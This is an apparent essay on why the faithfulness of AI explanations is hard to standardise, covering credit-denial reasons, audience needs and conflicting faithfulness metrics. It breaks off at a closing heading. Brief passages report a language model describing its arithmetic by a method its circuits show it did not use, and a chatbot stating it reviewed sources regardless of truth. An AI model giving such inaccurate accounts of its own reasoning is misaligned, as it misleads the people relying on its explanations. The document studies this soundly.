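# Why the Faithfulness of AI Explanations Is Hard to Standardise

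## What a faithful explanation is

Explainable AI is the field that tries to show why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Developers build a modern model by running a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, and even they cannot read reasons off those numbers. Researchers have devised many ways of producing an explanation, meaning any account of why a model gave an output. An explanation is faithful if it correctly represents what the model did. Most people who want explanations want faithful ones, but they have no agreed way to measure faithfulness, and the first difficulty is the concept itself.

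Consumer credit is a good example because US law has long required lenders to give reasons when they refuse someone. Suppose a bank's scoring model turns down an applicant, and the bank's letter gives three reasons: insufficient income, length of residence, and the age of the applicant's car. What would have to be true of the model for those reasons to be accurate?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets the rule for lenders. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". So the letter is defective if it cites length of residence and the model never used it. It is also defective if the car's age weighed heavily and the bank left it out. The CFPB gives "age of automobile" as an example of a reason that a lender must disclose even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness.

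A model may use dozens of factors, most of which lowered the score a little, but the letter can list only a few "principal" ones. The CFPB accepts more than one way of choosing them. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for income and 5 for residence. People who only just passed average 14 and 15, so residence is the larger shortfall, by 10 points to 4. All applicants together average 22 and 16, which makes income the larger shortfall, by 12 points to 11. The main reason for the refusal changes with the comparison group, even though the model is the same and the arithmetic is right both times.

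Complex models make this harder. The CFPB warned in *Circular 2022-03* (2022) that with some algorithms it may be "difficult—if not impossible" to identify the reasons accurately. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, but the statute and official commentary still require accurate reasons, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

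### Forms of explanation

The bank could have explained its decision in other ways, and they would not all have told the applicant the same thing.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output. In a typical method for credit, described in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), the lender compares the applicant with the profile of someone the model would accept, then divides the difference in predicted risk of default among the features. The shares add up exactly to that difference, but *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that this does not show that the lender picked the right profile for comparison. A large share for a group of related fields, such as those on revolving credit, also does not show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.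 Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' feature rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

A rationale is a subset of the input, usually a few highlighted words in a text, identified as the part that mattered, without numerical scores.

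A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example "Had you earned $5,000 more, your request for credit would have been approved". It contrasts this with the principal reasons in a refusal letter, which are the factors that counted most against the applicant. A bankruptcy, which can't be undone, may have counted most against an applicant even though a modest rise in income would have changed the decision. Both explanations would then be true but name different features.

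Research on language models has added two more forms of explanation. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. A circuit describes the internal parts of a model, and the connections between them, that turn a given input into an output. Researchers find circuits by inspecting and altering the model's internal activity.

People usually produce explanations like these for a model that already exists, so they are called post-hoc. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short table of points for each factor. Such a table is its own explanation, so it can hardly be unfaithful. Using only readable models may not solve the whole problem, however. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs to be verified. Their example is attention, the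 mechanism by which a language model weights some words more than others as it processes a text. Many researchers read the attention weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, argue that a regression model, the textbook case of a readable method, may be too large to explain, while a sparse neural network might be explainable. On their definition, a model is explainable only if somebody can represent it accurately, in a language the audience understands, and in a way that serves the purpose at hand.

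### Faithfulness and what it is not

The usual definition of faithfulness comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on systems that process language. They define it as how accurately an explanation reflects "the true reasoning process of the model", and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still relies on this definition. Shanklin and colleagues word their definition slightly differently, as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input.

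The change of wording is not trivial. Anyone can observe a model's behaviour by feeding it inputs, but it is much less obvious what a model's reasoning process is, or how to compare it with an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg raised this question themselves. They found no standard definition in the literature, only a variety of tests, and they traced the tests to three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
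- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation that shifts when a trivial change to the input leaves the decision alone is then suspect.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. A tester can then erase the supposedly important words and see whether the decision changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg wisely reported these assumptions without endorsing them all. The assumption about pairs of models is hard to believe as it stands, since the many correct ways to add two numbers all give the same sum.

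Addition also gives an example of an explanation that is plausible but false. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model of the time. Anthropic summarised the research in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). To add 36 and 59, the model ran two computations in parallel, one estimating the size of the answer and the other working out its last digit, and combined them to get 95. When someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the 1, which a teacher would accept. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide. The researchers could reject the model's explanation as false only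 because they had another one, the circuit, that they trusted more. They acknowledge that their tools capture a fraction of the computation and may introduce artefacts.

A wrong explanation of how a model did a sum does little harm, but the stakes are higher in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes it describes how the model actually reached the prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such a setting. An implausible one would at least have put the judge on guard.

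A faithful explanation can look wrong because the model is wrong. One image classifier, reported in 2017, had learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag that appeared on the horse pictures in its data. A heat map is a feature attribution laid over an image, and a faithful one for this classifier would highlight the tag, not the horse. Many viewers would blame the heat map. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, that a person looking at an odd heat map cannot tell a flawed model from a flawed explanation. A bad explanation method might also highlight the horse and lead people to trust a classifier that relied on the tag.

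Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all. If people could tell whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human annotators' reasons is no better, because an explanation method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

Faithfulness also differs from interpretability, which is how well a given person can understand a model or its outputs. A complete printout of a model's numbers and operations would contain no errors, but nobody could read it. Circuits are easier to read but still difficult. Anthropic reported that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of why language models fail on realistic tests, shows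 only the dominant layers and pathways in its main-text graphs, and even the expanded version omits the weakest connections to stay readable. Each cut may leave out something the model did. How much to cut depends on the reader, since an engineer can use a graph that a loan applicant couldn't understand.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

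An explanation can also be faithful and useless, as some experimental evidence suggests. Certain text classifiers work in two steps. A selector picks out some words, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had generally accepted the selected words as a faithful rationale, since the predictor provably had no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, pointed out that the selector could determine the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words, for instance by choosing words near the start of a review for "positive" and near the end for "negative". To test whether the pattern of selection carried such information, they trained a separate classifier to predict the model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews with two possible verdicts, it reached 69% accuracy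 for one well-known system and 54% for another, where chance was 50%. On news stories with four possible topics, it reached 41% and 35%, where chance was 25%. They note that this does not prove the predictor used the code, but it does show that the accepted notion of a faithful rationale allows it to. They concluded that the requirement of faithfulness was itself "vague and incomplete".

### Degrees of faithfulness

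Faithfulness is still a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will differ from what the model did for some inputs. A determined critic can therefore always find a counterexample, and they thought the many papers that did so were unproductive. Their argument applies to any explanation short enough to be useful, though not to one as detailed as the model, like the printout.

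Their remedy was to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions, or faithful for some regions of the input but not others. They left it to other researchers to define when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that any measure of faithfulness should be capable of refuting the explanation. Some methods fail such a test because they produce the same explanation after an experimenter replaces the model's learned numbers with random ones, which shows that they are not describing what the model learned.

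### What a standard would need

Drink-driving limits are an example of a working standard. Everyone involved agrees to measure the concentration of alcohol in the blood. Two competent laboratories testing the same sample will report nearly the same figure, and the law fixes the concentration at which driving becomes an offence. A standard for faithful explanations would also need an agreed thing to measure, a procedure that gives the same result whoever carries it out, and a level that counts as enough, but faithfulness currently has none of these.

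Researchers agree on the wording of the definition, but much less on what to measure. Shanklin and colleagues describe faithfulness as a shared requirement that is not fully specified. For example, a set of highlighted words may mean that the model's prediction depended on those words, or that those words would have been enough to produce it, and either can be true without the other.

Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, including measures of faithfulness. They sorted the measures into 41 groups and reported that the field had no standardised protocols and no consensus on which measures to use. Two auditors who each choose a respectable test of faithfulness can reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation.

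Nobody has settled how faithful an explanation has to be. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, written six years after Jacovi and Goldberg raised the question, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. If the bank tested its three reasons and got a faithfulness score of 0.7, it would have no accepted pass mark to compare that score with.

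## Who the explanation is for

Some people would say that the bank has no pass mark because there could never be one. Explanations are for people, and one that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to the applicant whom the bank has refused. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes the evaluation of interpretability as "inherently subjective" because it centres on human understanding. In steps, the argument goes like this:

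1. Interpretability is a relation between an explanation and a person. Neither a model nor an explanation has it alone.
2. People differ in what they know and in what they want an explanation for.
3. The same explanation will therefore be good for some people and bad for others, so no single score can be right for everyone.

The claim that interpretability is relative to a person has respectable support. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) reports Zhou and Danks's view that a model is interpretable only for a specific audience, such as engineers, users or the people it affects. Some philosophers also hold that the meaning of a question depends on its context. In Bas van Fraassen's theory, which *Explanation from Specification* (2020) applies to machine learning, someone who asks "why" may want causes, a justification, a purpose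 or a function. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her may want to know which factors lowered her score, or why a bank should consider the age of her car at all. A list of factors answers only the first question. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) argues that nobody can even evaluate an explanation without reference to what the person receiving it already knows.

People do differ, but in this argument all their differences count as the same kind, whether they are differences in need or in taste. Someone buying spectacles chooses the frame by taste. The right lens depends on her eyes and on whether she wants to read or drive, yet opticians measure every lens in the same unit.

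### Taste, knowledge and task

Readers' tastes are especially hard to standardise for. Girmay and Möhrle (2025), in *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany*, compared four ways of explaining a warning that a dairy cow may have mastitis, an udder infection: a short text, a set of rules giving the healthy range for each measurement, a comparison with the rest of the herd, and a chart of the cow's measurements over time. In an earlier survey, 14 German farmers had rated the formats, with no clear favourite. The researchers then asked 13 people at software companies which format would suit farmers best. Six chose the rules and only one chose the herd comparison, although most of the farmers had responded well to it. Some assumed that farmers wanted as little detail as possible, but one farmer had complained that the text wasn't detailed enough.

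The samples are too small for the numbers to mean much, but the problem is real. If two farmers understand the chart and the rules equally well but prefer different ones, no measurement will show that either is mistaken. A standard could require software to offer both formats, but it couldn't rank them. Some of the variation probably wasn't a matter of taste, since several farmers wanted to switch formats to suit the situation. Liking an explanation is also a poor guide to its quality. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) concludes that researchers should not rely on users' ratings without also using objective measures.

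Differences in knowledge are easier to handle because researchers can test for them. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) describes a game in which a speaker explains an image classifier's prediction to a listener who cannot see the image and has to guess the prediction. A doctor, a nurse and a patient may need different words, but the score always measures whether the listener guessed correctly. This tests communication, not faithfulness, because a speaker who just named the prediction would score very well. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) separates the evidence in an explanation from the way someone communicates it. The bank could word the same attribution differently for its analysts and its applicants. If the two versions contradicted each other, at least one would be wrong, whoever was reading.

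People also need different explanations for different tasks. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) contrasts a farmer deciding when to plant, who may need an explanation of a single forecast, with a government body setting water policy, which may need an overview of how the model behaves. Each explanation could be accurate and still be useless to the other party. But two farmers making the same decision would need much the same explanation, largely regardless of their preferences.

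One score cannot serve every reader and every task, but a standard can name the reader and the task and set a test for each combination. This would be laborious but possible. Software engineers already work this way. *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026) calls explanation needs "highly subjective" but describes how engineers translate them into formal requirements. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) also finds these needs highly individual, and takes this as a reason to elicit them carefully.

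### Who differs, and how

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) offers a way to describe an explanation's readers and their tasks. It sorts everyone with an interest in an explanation into four communities. Developers want to test and debug their systems. Theorists want to understand how neural networks work. Ethicists, who in this scheme include policymakers, lawyers and journalists, want assurance that a system is fair and accountable. Users want help deciding whether to act on an output, or help justifying what they did.

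Preece and colleagues blamed these differences for the field's failure to agree on what "explainable" means. They borrowed a distinction from software engineering, suggesting that developers and theorists care mostly about "building the system right", while users and ethicists care more about "building the right system". They admitted that they might be overgeneralising.

They also thought the communities' concerns were broadly compatible, and proposed a single explanation with layers that each community could open as needed. Their example is a wildlife monitor that labels a picture "gorilla". The innermost layer is a heat map tied to the model's internal states, mainly for developers and theorists. The middle layer names the highlighted parts as features of a gorilla, so that a user can see whether the model was right for the right reasons. The outer layer shows that the system does not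 label pictures of humans as gorillas, which an ethicist would want to know. Since each layer builds on the one beneath, an unfaithful heat map would be a problem for all four communities, including those that never look at it.

However, a person's community is only a rough guide to what she needs. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that a doctor and a patient may both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, though they know very different things. An auditor may want the same feature-by-feature detail as an engineer without having the engineer's training. Suresh and colleagues therefore described what people know separately from what they need.

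Suresh and colleagues classify knowledge as formal (theory from textbooks), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. A loan applicant may know nothing about machine learning but a good deal about how lenders have treated her neighbourhood. Suresh and colleagues would call an explanation of a lending decision incomplete if it ignored this history. They may be right, but a faithful explanation could leave the history out because it is not part of what the model did.

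They divided needs into long-term goals (such as trust), shorter-term objectives (such as contesting a decision), and immediate tasks (such as working out how much each factor influenced an output). People with different objectives often share a task. For example, a regulator checking that a lender has obeyed the law and a scientist looking for new hypotheses both need to know how different factors influenced an output.

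There are many roles, and people move between them, but Suresh and colleagues listed only seven objectives and five tasks. This is encouraging for anyone trying to write a standard. Although the researchers expected the lists to grow, a test designed for one task could still serve everyone who has to perform it.

### What different groups say they want

The evidence on how far real groups disagree is mixed. The sharpest conflict comes from a Swiss hospital, where Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues spent about a year following the design of a system for a neurological intensive care unit (*Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, 2023). The system predicts whether a patient who has had a bleed around the brain will develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, a dangerous loss of blood supply, within 48 hours. The researchers surveyed 95 doctors and nurses,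 ran a focus group of three clinicians and three developers, and held 11 interviews with people from both sides. They report a total of 112 clinicians and developers, but this is the sum of those figures, so it may count some people twice.

Developers and clinicians had opposed goals. The developers wanted clinicians to understand what the model was doing, so they displayed Shapley values, a kind of feature attribution, which show how much each measurement contributed to the risk at each moment. One senior doctor objected, "I am not a mathematician." The doctor wanted to know whether the results made sense clinically, what the team had done on the day the risk was high, and whether a particular drug would lower the risk.

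Developers relied on the data, while clinicians treated the prediction as one piece of evidence among others, because the system "cannot see, hear, or touch the patient". Developers also hoped the model would reveal unknown patterns, but clinicians said they would trust it only if it relied on established medical knowledge. One doctor saw that a high white blood cell count had raised the risk score and wondered whether this was just a random correlation.

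The three contrasts come from interviews about one system in one hospital, and only four of the participants were developers. The conflict may also have less to do with faithfulness than it seems. The doctor who wondered about the white blood cells was not asking for an unfaithful explanation. If the attribution was accurate, it gave the doctor a reason to question the model, which is one of the main purposes of explanations. But a developer who hid the unfamiliar measurements to win doctors' trust would make the explanation more plausible and less faithful.

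Larger surveys have found more agreement. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 people who build it or put it into products, and 56 policymakers. The survey covered transparency, which is broader than explanation, and asked about 13 features, including plain-language explanations but also privacy policies, independent audits and information about training data.

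End-users, builders and policymakers largely agreed on what transparency means and what it is for. All three groups cared most about accurate outputs and the protection of personal data, and they gave the 13 features similar average importance ratings of 82 out of 100 for end-users, 84 for builders and 83 for policymakers. But excluding those who did not know, an average of only 47% of end-users said a given feature was available in the tool they used, compared with 65% of builders and 60% of policymakers. Only 28% of end-users said current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Builders seem to be either better at finding the features they want or more likely to be given them.

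Smith and colleagues also tested whether priorities change with the situation. Everyone first imagined asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is, and chose the three features that would be most useful. Each group then considered a scenario of its own:

| Group | Second scenario | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| End-users | Asking a chatbot about a headache that has lasted four hours | The share choosing a statement of what the system should be used for rose from 12% to 44% |
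| Builders | Choosing a model for a new product | The share choosing at least one governance feature, such as audits or public documentation, rose from 56% to 77% |
| Policymakers | Using a chatbot to research a briefing on AI rules | No shift towards governance features |

One possible reason the policymakers did not shift is that they were still just checking a chatbot's answer, as in the question about the pole. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single standard can serve every use of generative AI. That is fair if a standard means one fixed list of features. But the same people changed their choices when the task and the stakes changed, so a standard that varied with the task might capture much of the variation.

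The survey measured what people want, but it cannot show whether the explanations they would get are faithful. In the question about the pole, 74% of respondents chose an explanation, more than chose any other feature. The explanation offered was a statement that the chatbot had reviewed multiple sources and selected the one with the strongest scientific consensus. A chatbot can produce that statement whether or not it is true.

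A survey about dentistry in Romania, *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* (Mihut, Pantea and colleagues, 2026), found even less disagreement. Its 287 respondents were dental professionals, legal professionals, forensic physicians, and a mixed group that included health administrators and patient representatives. The median rating for the importance of clear explanations was 10 out of 10, and 87.8% would not trust a recommendation if they could not verify the reasoning behind it. After correction for the number of comparisons, the groups did not differ significantly on transparency, ethics or patient protection. They differed on other matters, such as who is responsible for an incorrect diagnosis made with AI. 46% of the legal professionals would hold the institution responsible, compared with 20% of the dental professionals.

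This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The survey included only 21 forensic physicians, and at least half of them gave the top mark, which leaves the scale little room to show differences. People may also agree that explanations should be clear but disagree about which ones are clear.

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described several uses of an AI system to 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 online workers with experience of investing. The participants rated how important 12 qualities of an explanation were for these uses, from 1 to 5. Faithfulness, defined as being "truthful to how the AI gives recommendations", had the highest overall average in both groups, at 4.30 for the experts and 4.38 for the workers. Its averages were higher for auditing a model, at 4.54 and 4.78. For getting a sense of what a system can do,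 they fell to 4.09 and 4.12, and both groups rated ease of understanding above faithfulness.

The samples were small, and people's opinions about imagined uses may not predict what they would do, but the results are suggestive. The two groups did not differ significantly in how their priorities changed from one use to another. They did differ on qualities such as personalisation, the tailoring of an explanation to someone's needs and preferences, which the workers rated 4.28 and the experts 3.63 for getting a sense of what a system can do. Personalisation is about as close to a matter of taste as any of the 12 qualities, whereas both groups put faithfulness at the top.

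*ExCritique* (2026) reports a similar attitude among nine practitioners. They emphasised that no single definition of a good explanation fits every task, but five of them named factual accuracy as a useful objective measure. Factual accuracy differs from faithfulness, since an explanation can contain only true facts about the world and still misdescribe the model.

### Why the audience matters to faithfulness

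The argument from subjectivity may seem irrelevant to faithfulness, because it is about interpretability, which depends on the reader. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, and who reads the explanation doesn't change what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether. On this view, a standard could deal with faithfulness first and leave designers to consider the audience later.

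Nobody's opinion can make an explanation faithful. But before testers can compare an explanation with a model, they have to know what the explanation claims, and that depends on how people will use it. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) argues that evidence has no meaning until somebody interprets it. For example, the word "income" with the number 0.4 beside it is neither true nor false until somebody interprets the number.

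In the hospital system, for example, clinicians wanted to ask how a patient's risk would change if something else changed. The developers could have let them alter a measurement and see the new score, but Bienefeld and colleagues thought this could mislead the clinicians. The model had learned only correlations, so entering a lower value for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, might reduce the score even if lowering the patient's creatinine would not reduce the risk. The new score would correctly show a developer how the model responds to a different input, but a doctor choosing a treatment might take it as a prediction of what would happen to the patient, which could be badly wrong.

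The doctor's mistake is arguably about the patient, which would leave the explanation faithful to the model. The bank's letter is a harder case because both readings of it are about the model. Whether residence or income was the main reason depended on whether the bank compared the applicant with people who had only just passed or with all applicants. An applicant who hopes to pass next time has good reason to care about the people who only just passed, since their scores are closest to the one she needs. A researcher studying how the bank treats its applicants in general might prefer the comparison with all applicants. Once the explanation's use has determined the comparison, the main reason can be calculated.

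In the paper that called the requirement of faithfulness incomplete, Jacovi and Goldberg reached a similar conclusion about highlighted words. A reader may take the highlight as evidence for a decision the model made after reading the whole text, or as a summary containing everything the decision rested on. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that the interpretation people expect depends heavily on the task and the use, and that designers should identify it before they build the system.

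A more radical view would let the audience's needs decide how true an explanation has to be. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that the point of explaining a model is to make it understandable to its stakeholders. If so, researchers can relax the condition that explanations be true, which Páez considers impossible to meet for many machine-learning models. This view has some merit, since any short explanation simplifies. But an approximation is safe to use only if somebody can find out how far off it is, which requires a measure of faithfulness. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) asks why nobody should offer oncologists a hypnotising explanation if the only aim were to make more of them trust an AI's diagnoses. It maintains that an account of explanation can depend on the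 audience without being subjective.

Some subjectivity remains, because somebody has to choose which question an explanation should answer and how much faithfulness to give up for clarity. The parties may have different interests in the choice of question. A bank, for example, might prefer whichever comparison makes its decision look most reasonable. The people Liao and colleagues surveyed seemed willing to trade some faithfulness for clarity in some uses. These are value judgements, and a regulator can make them openly and in advance. Regulators who judge differently can still measure faithfulness the same way, just as countries with different drink-driving limits can all measure blood alcohol the same way.

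Taste mainly affects how an explanation is presented. Dembinsky and colleagues wrote that human interpretation ultimately shapes measures of two properties, plausibility and parsimony (how brief and simple an explanation is). They did not include faithfulness, although researchers had measured it more often, and in more ways, than any other property. Differences between audiences can explain only part of the disagreement over how to measure faithfulness, because many of the measures involve no audience.

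## How faithfulness is measured, and how the metrics conflict

A faithfulness metric takes a model and an explanation and produces a number. Most metrics that don't involve an audience assume that if an explanation names the features that mattered, changing those features should change the model's output, and changing the rest should not. The tester alters the input, runs the model again and checks how the output changes. But the tester has to choose which features to alter and what to replace them with, and different choices can reverse the result.

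Suppose, for example, that a bank's model gives each applicant a denial score based on three facts: a missed card payment (A), a missed loan payment (B) and a change of address in the past year (C). The score starts at 0.1. It rises by 0.6 if A or B holds, with nothing extra if both do, and by 0.3 if C holds. All three hold for one applicant, so her score is 1.0. For now, removing a fact means setting it to "no".

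| Facts that hold | Denial score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| C only | 0.4 |
| A only, B only, or A and B | 0.7 |
| A and C, B and C, or all three | 1.0 |

### Removing features and keeping them

Two of the best-known metrics come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the words that supported each answer. Write s(x) for the model's score on the full input x, and R for the rationale, the features that the explanation names. Then:

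comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when the tester removes the named features, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when the tester keeps only those features, so lower is better.

Suppose the bank's letter names only A. Removing A leaves the score at 1.0 because B still holds, so comprehensiveness is 0. Keeping only A gives a score of 0.7, so sufficiency is 0.3. If the letter names only C, removing C lowers the score to 0.7 and keeping only C gives 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3 and sufficiency is 0.6. C is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, but A is better by sufficiency, for which lower values are better.

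Both metrics are correct. The score did not depend on A, because B would have had the same effect, but A alone gets closer to the full score than C alone does. Which of these facts a letter should include depends on its claim about the model.

The metrics still disagree when the letter names two facts. Naming A and B gives a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.3, while naming A and C gives 0.3 and 0, so comprehensiveness favours the first pair and sufficiency the second. Naming all three facts gives the best possible result on both metrics, but only because the letter no longer selects among the facts.

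The metrics also conflict on real models. On film reviews, *ERASER* compared words chosen by the model's attention weights with words chosen by gradients, which measure how much the model's score changes when each word is changed slightly. Gradients did better on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) but worse on sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097). On a fact-checking dataset, randomly chosen words had a sufficiency of 0.122, the same as attention and better than the 0.136 for gradients.

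Shanklin and colleagues proved that such conflicts extend beyond a particular pair of metrics. They constructed a model with four features and three explanations of one of its outputs. One explanation ranked first on comprehensiveness, another on sufficiency, and the third on a metric called infidelity. The model was ordinary in that adding a feature never lowered its score.

The tester must also decide how many features to remove. An attribution scores every word, so the tester needs a cut-off for which words form the rationale. *ERASER* used the average length of the rationales that people had marked in each dataset, so the metric depends partly on human annotation habits, even though it was meant to be independent of them. It also proposed averaging results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Both methods are reasonable, but neither follows from the definition of faithfulness.

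### Testing the numbers in an attribution

Other metrics test an attribution's numbers directly. The most popular way of producing such numbers is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among its players. Start with a blank application and add the facts one at a time, in every possible order. A fact's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when its turn comes. In symbols, with n features and v(S) for the score when only the features in the set S are present:

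φᵢ = sum over every S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the example, C always adds 0.3. A adds 0.6 in the half of the orders where it comes before B and nothing in the other half, so its average is 0.3. B also averages 0.3, for the same reason. The three values sum to 0.9, the difference between the applicant's score and that of a blank application. Because they are equal, the bank can't use Shapley values to choose a reason if the letter has room for only one.

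Are these values faithful? Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed treating an attribution as a prediction of how the score will respond to changes in the input. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower is better:

infidelity = average over changes I of [ φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)) ]²

Here I is the change to the input, and φ·I is the fall in the score that the attribution predicts. To calculate φ·I, multiply each feature's attribution value by the change in that feature, then add the results.

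Whether the Shapley values (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) or a simpler attribution has the lower infidelity depends on which facts the tester removes. The simpler attribution lists the effect of removing each fact alone, (0, 0, 0.3). If the tester removes one fact at a time, it predicts every result and has an infidelity of 0. The Shapley values are wrong by 0.3 for A and for B, so their infidelity is 0.06. If the tester removes all three facts at once, the score falls by 0.9. The Shapley values predict that exactly, while the simpler attribution predicts 0.3 and has an infidelity of 0.36.

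Yeh and colleagues proved this in general. The gradient is the best explanation when the tester makes tiny changes to one feature at a time. If the tester instead removes one feature at a time, the best explanation is the list of each feature's individual effect, and under a certain weighting of groups of features, it is the Shapley values. They saw this as a strength of their metric because it brings many methods into one framework. But readers can learn little from a low infidelity score unless they know which changes the tester made.

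Faithfulness correlation, in the version that Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) defined in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, is more forgiving. The attribution need not predict the size of each fall, only rise and fall in step with it. The tester fixes a group size, picks groups of that size, and replaces the features in each group with reference values:

faithfulness correlation = correlation, over groups S of a fixed size, between the sum of φᵢ for i in S and s(x) − s(x with S replaced)

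With groups of one, the plain list (0, 0, 0.3) matches the falls in score exactly, so the correlation is 1, the best possible. With groups of two, removing A and B lowers the score by 0.6, though the list assigns that pair a total of 0. Removing C with either of the others lowers it by 0.3, and the list assigns those pairs 0.3. The correlation is now −1, the worst possible. The correlation is undefined for the Shapley values, because they give every group of a given size the same total and a correlation requires variation.

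Three features make the swing unusually large. A photograph has thousands of pixels, and Bhatt and colleagues sampled groups of them at random, which they acknowledged may not give an accurate estimate. The tester also still has to choose and report the group size.

### Deletion and insertion curves

For images, the usual metrics remove or add pixels gradually. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) ranks pixels by their importance in a heat map. Its deletion curve plots the model's score as the pixels are removed, most important first. A good heat map should make the score fall sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion curve starts from an image without the pixels and plots the score as they are restored in the same order, so a larger area is better.

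deletion = area under s(x without the top k features), as k goes from none to all

insertion = area under s(the top k features alone), as k goes from none to all

In the same loan example, the ranking C, A, B gives deletion scores of 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, and the ranking A, C, B gives 1.0, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.1. Joining the points with straight lines and dividing the area under them by the number of steps gives 0.65 and 0.75, so the ranking that starts with C is better. Insertion gives each ranking the same area as before, but a larger area is now better, so the ranking that starts with A is better.

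With images, the style of a heat map also affects the curves. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. It recommends deletion as the sounder test because the altered images stay closer to the original at first. This is a fair argument, but the paper's own method leads on deletion, while RISE does well on insertion. Studies also differ in how many pixels they change. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most continue until every pixel has changed, but some stop at 50%, 30% or 3.6%.

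### What takes the place of a removed feature

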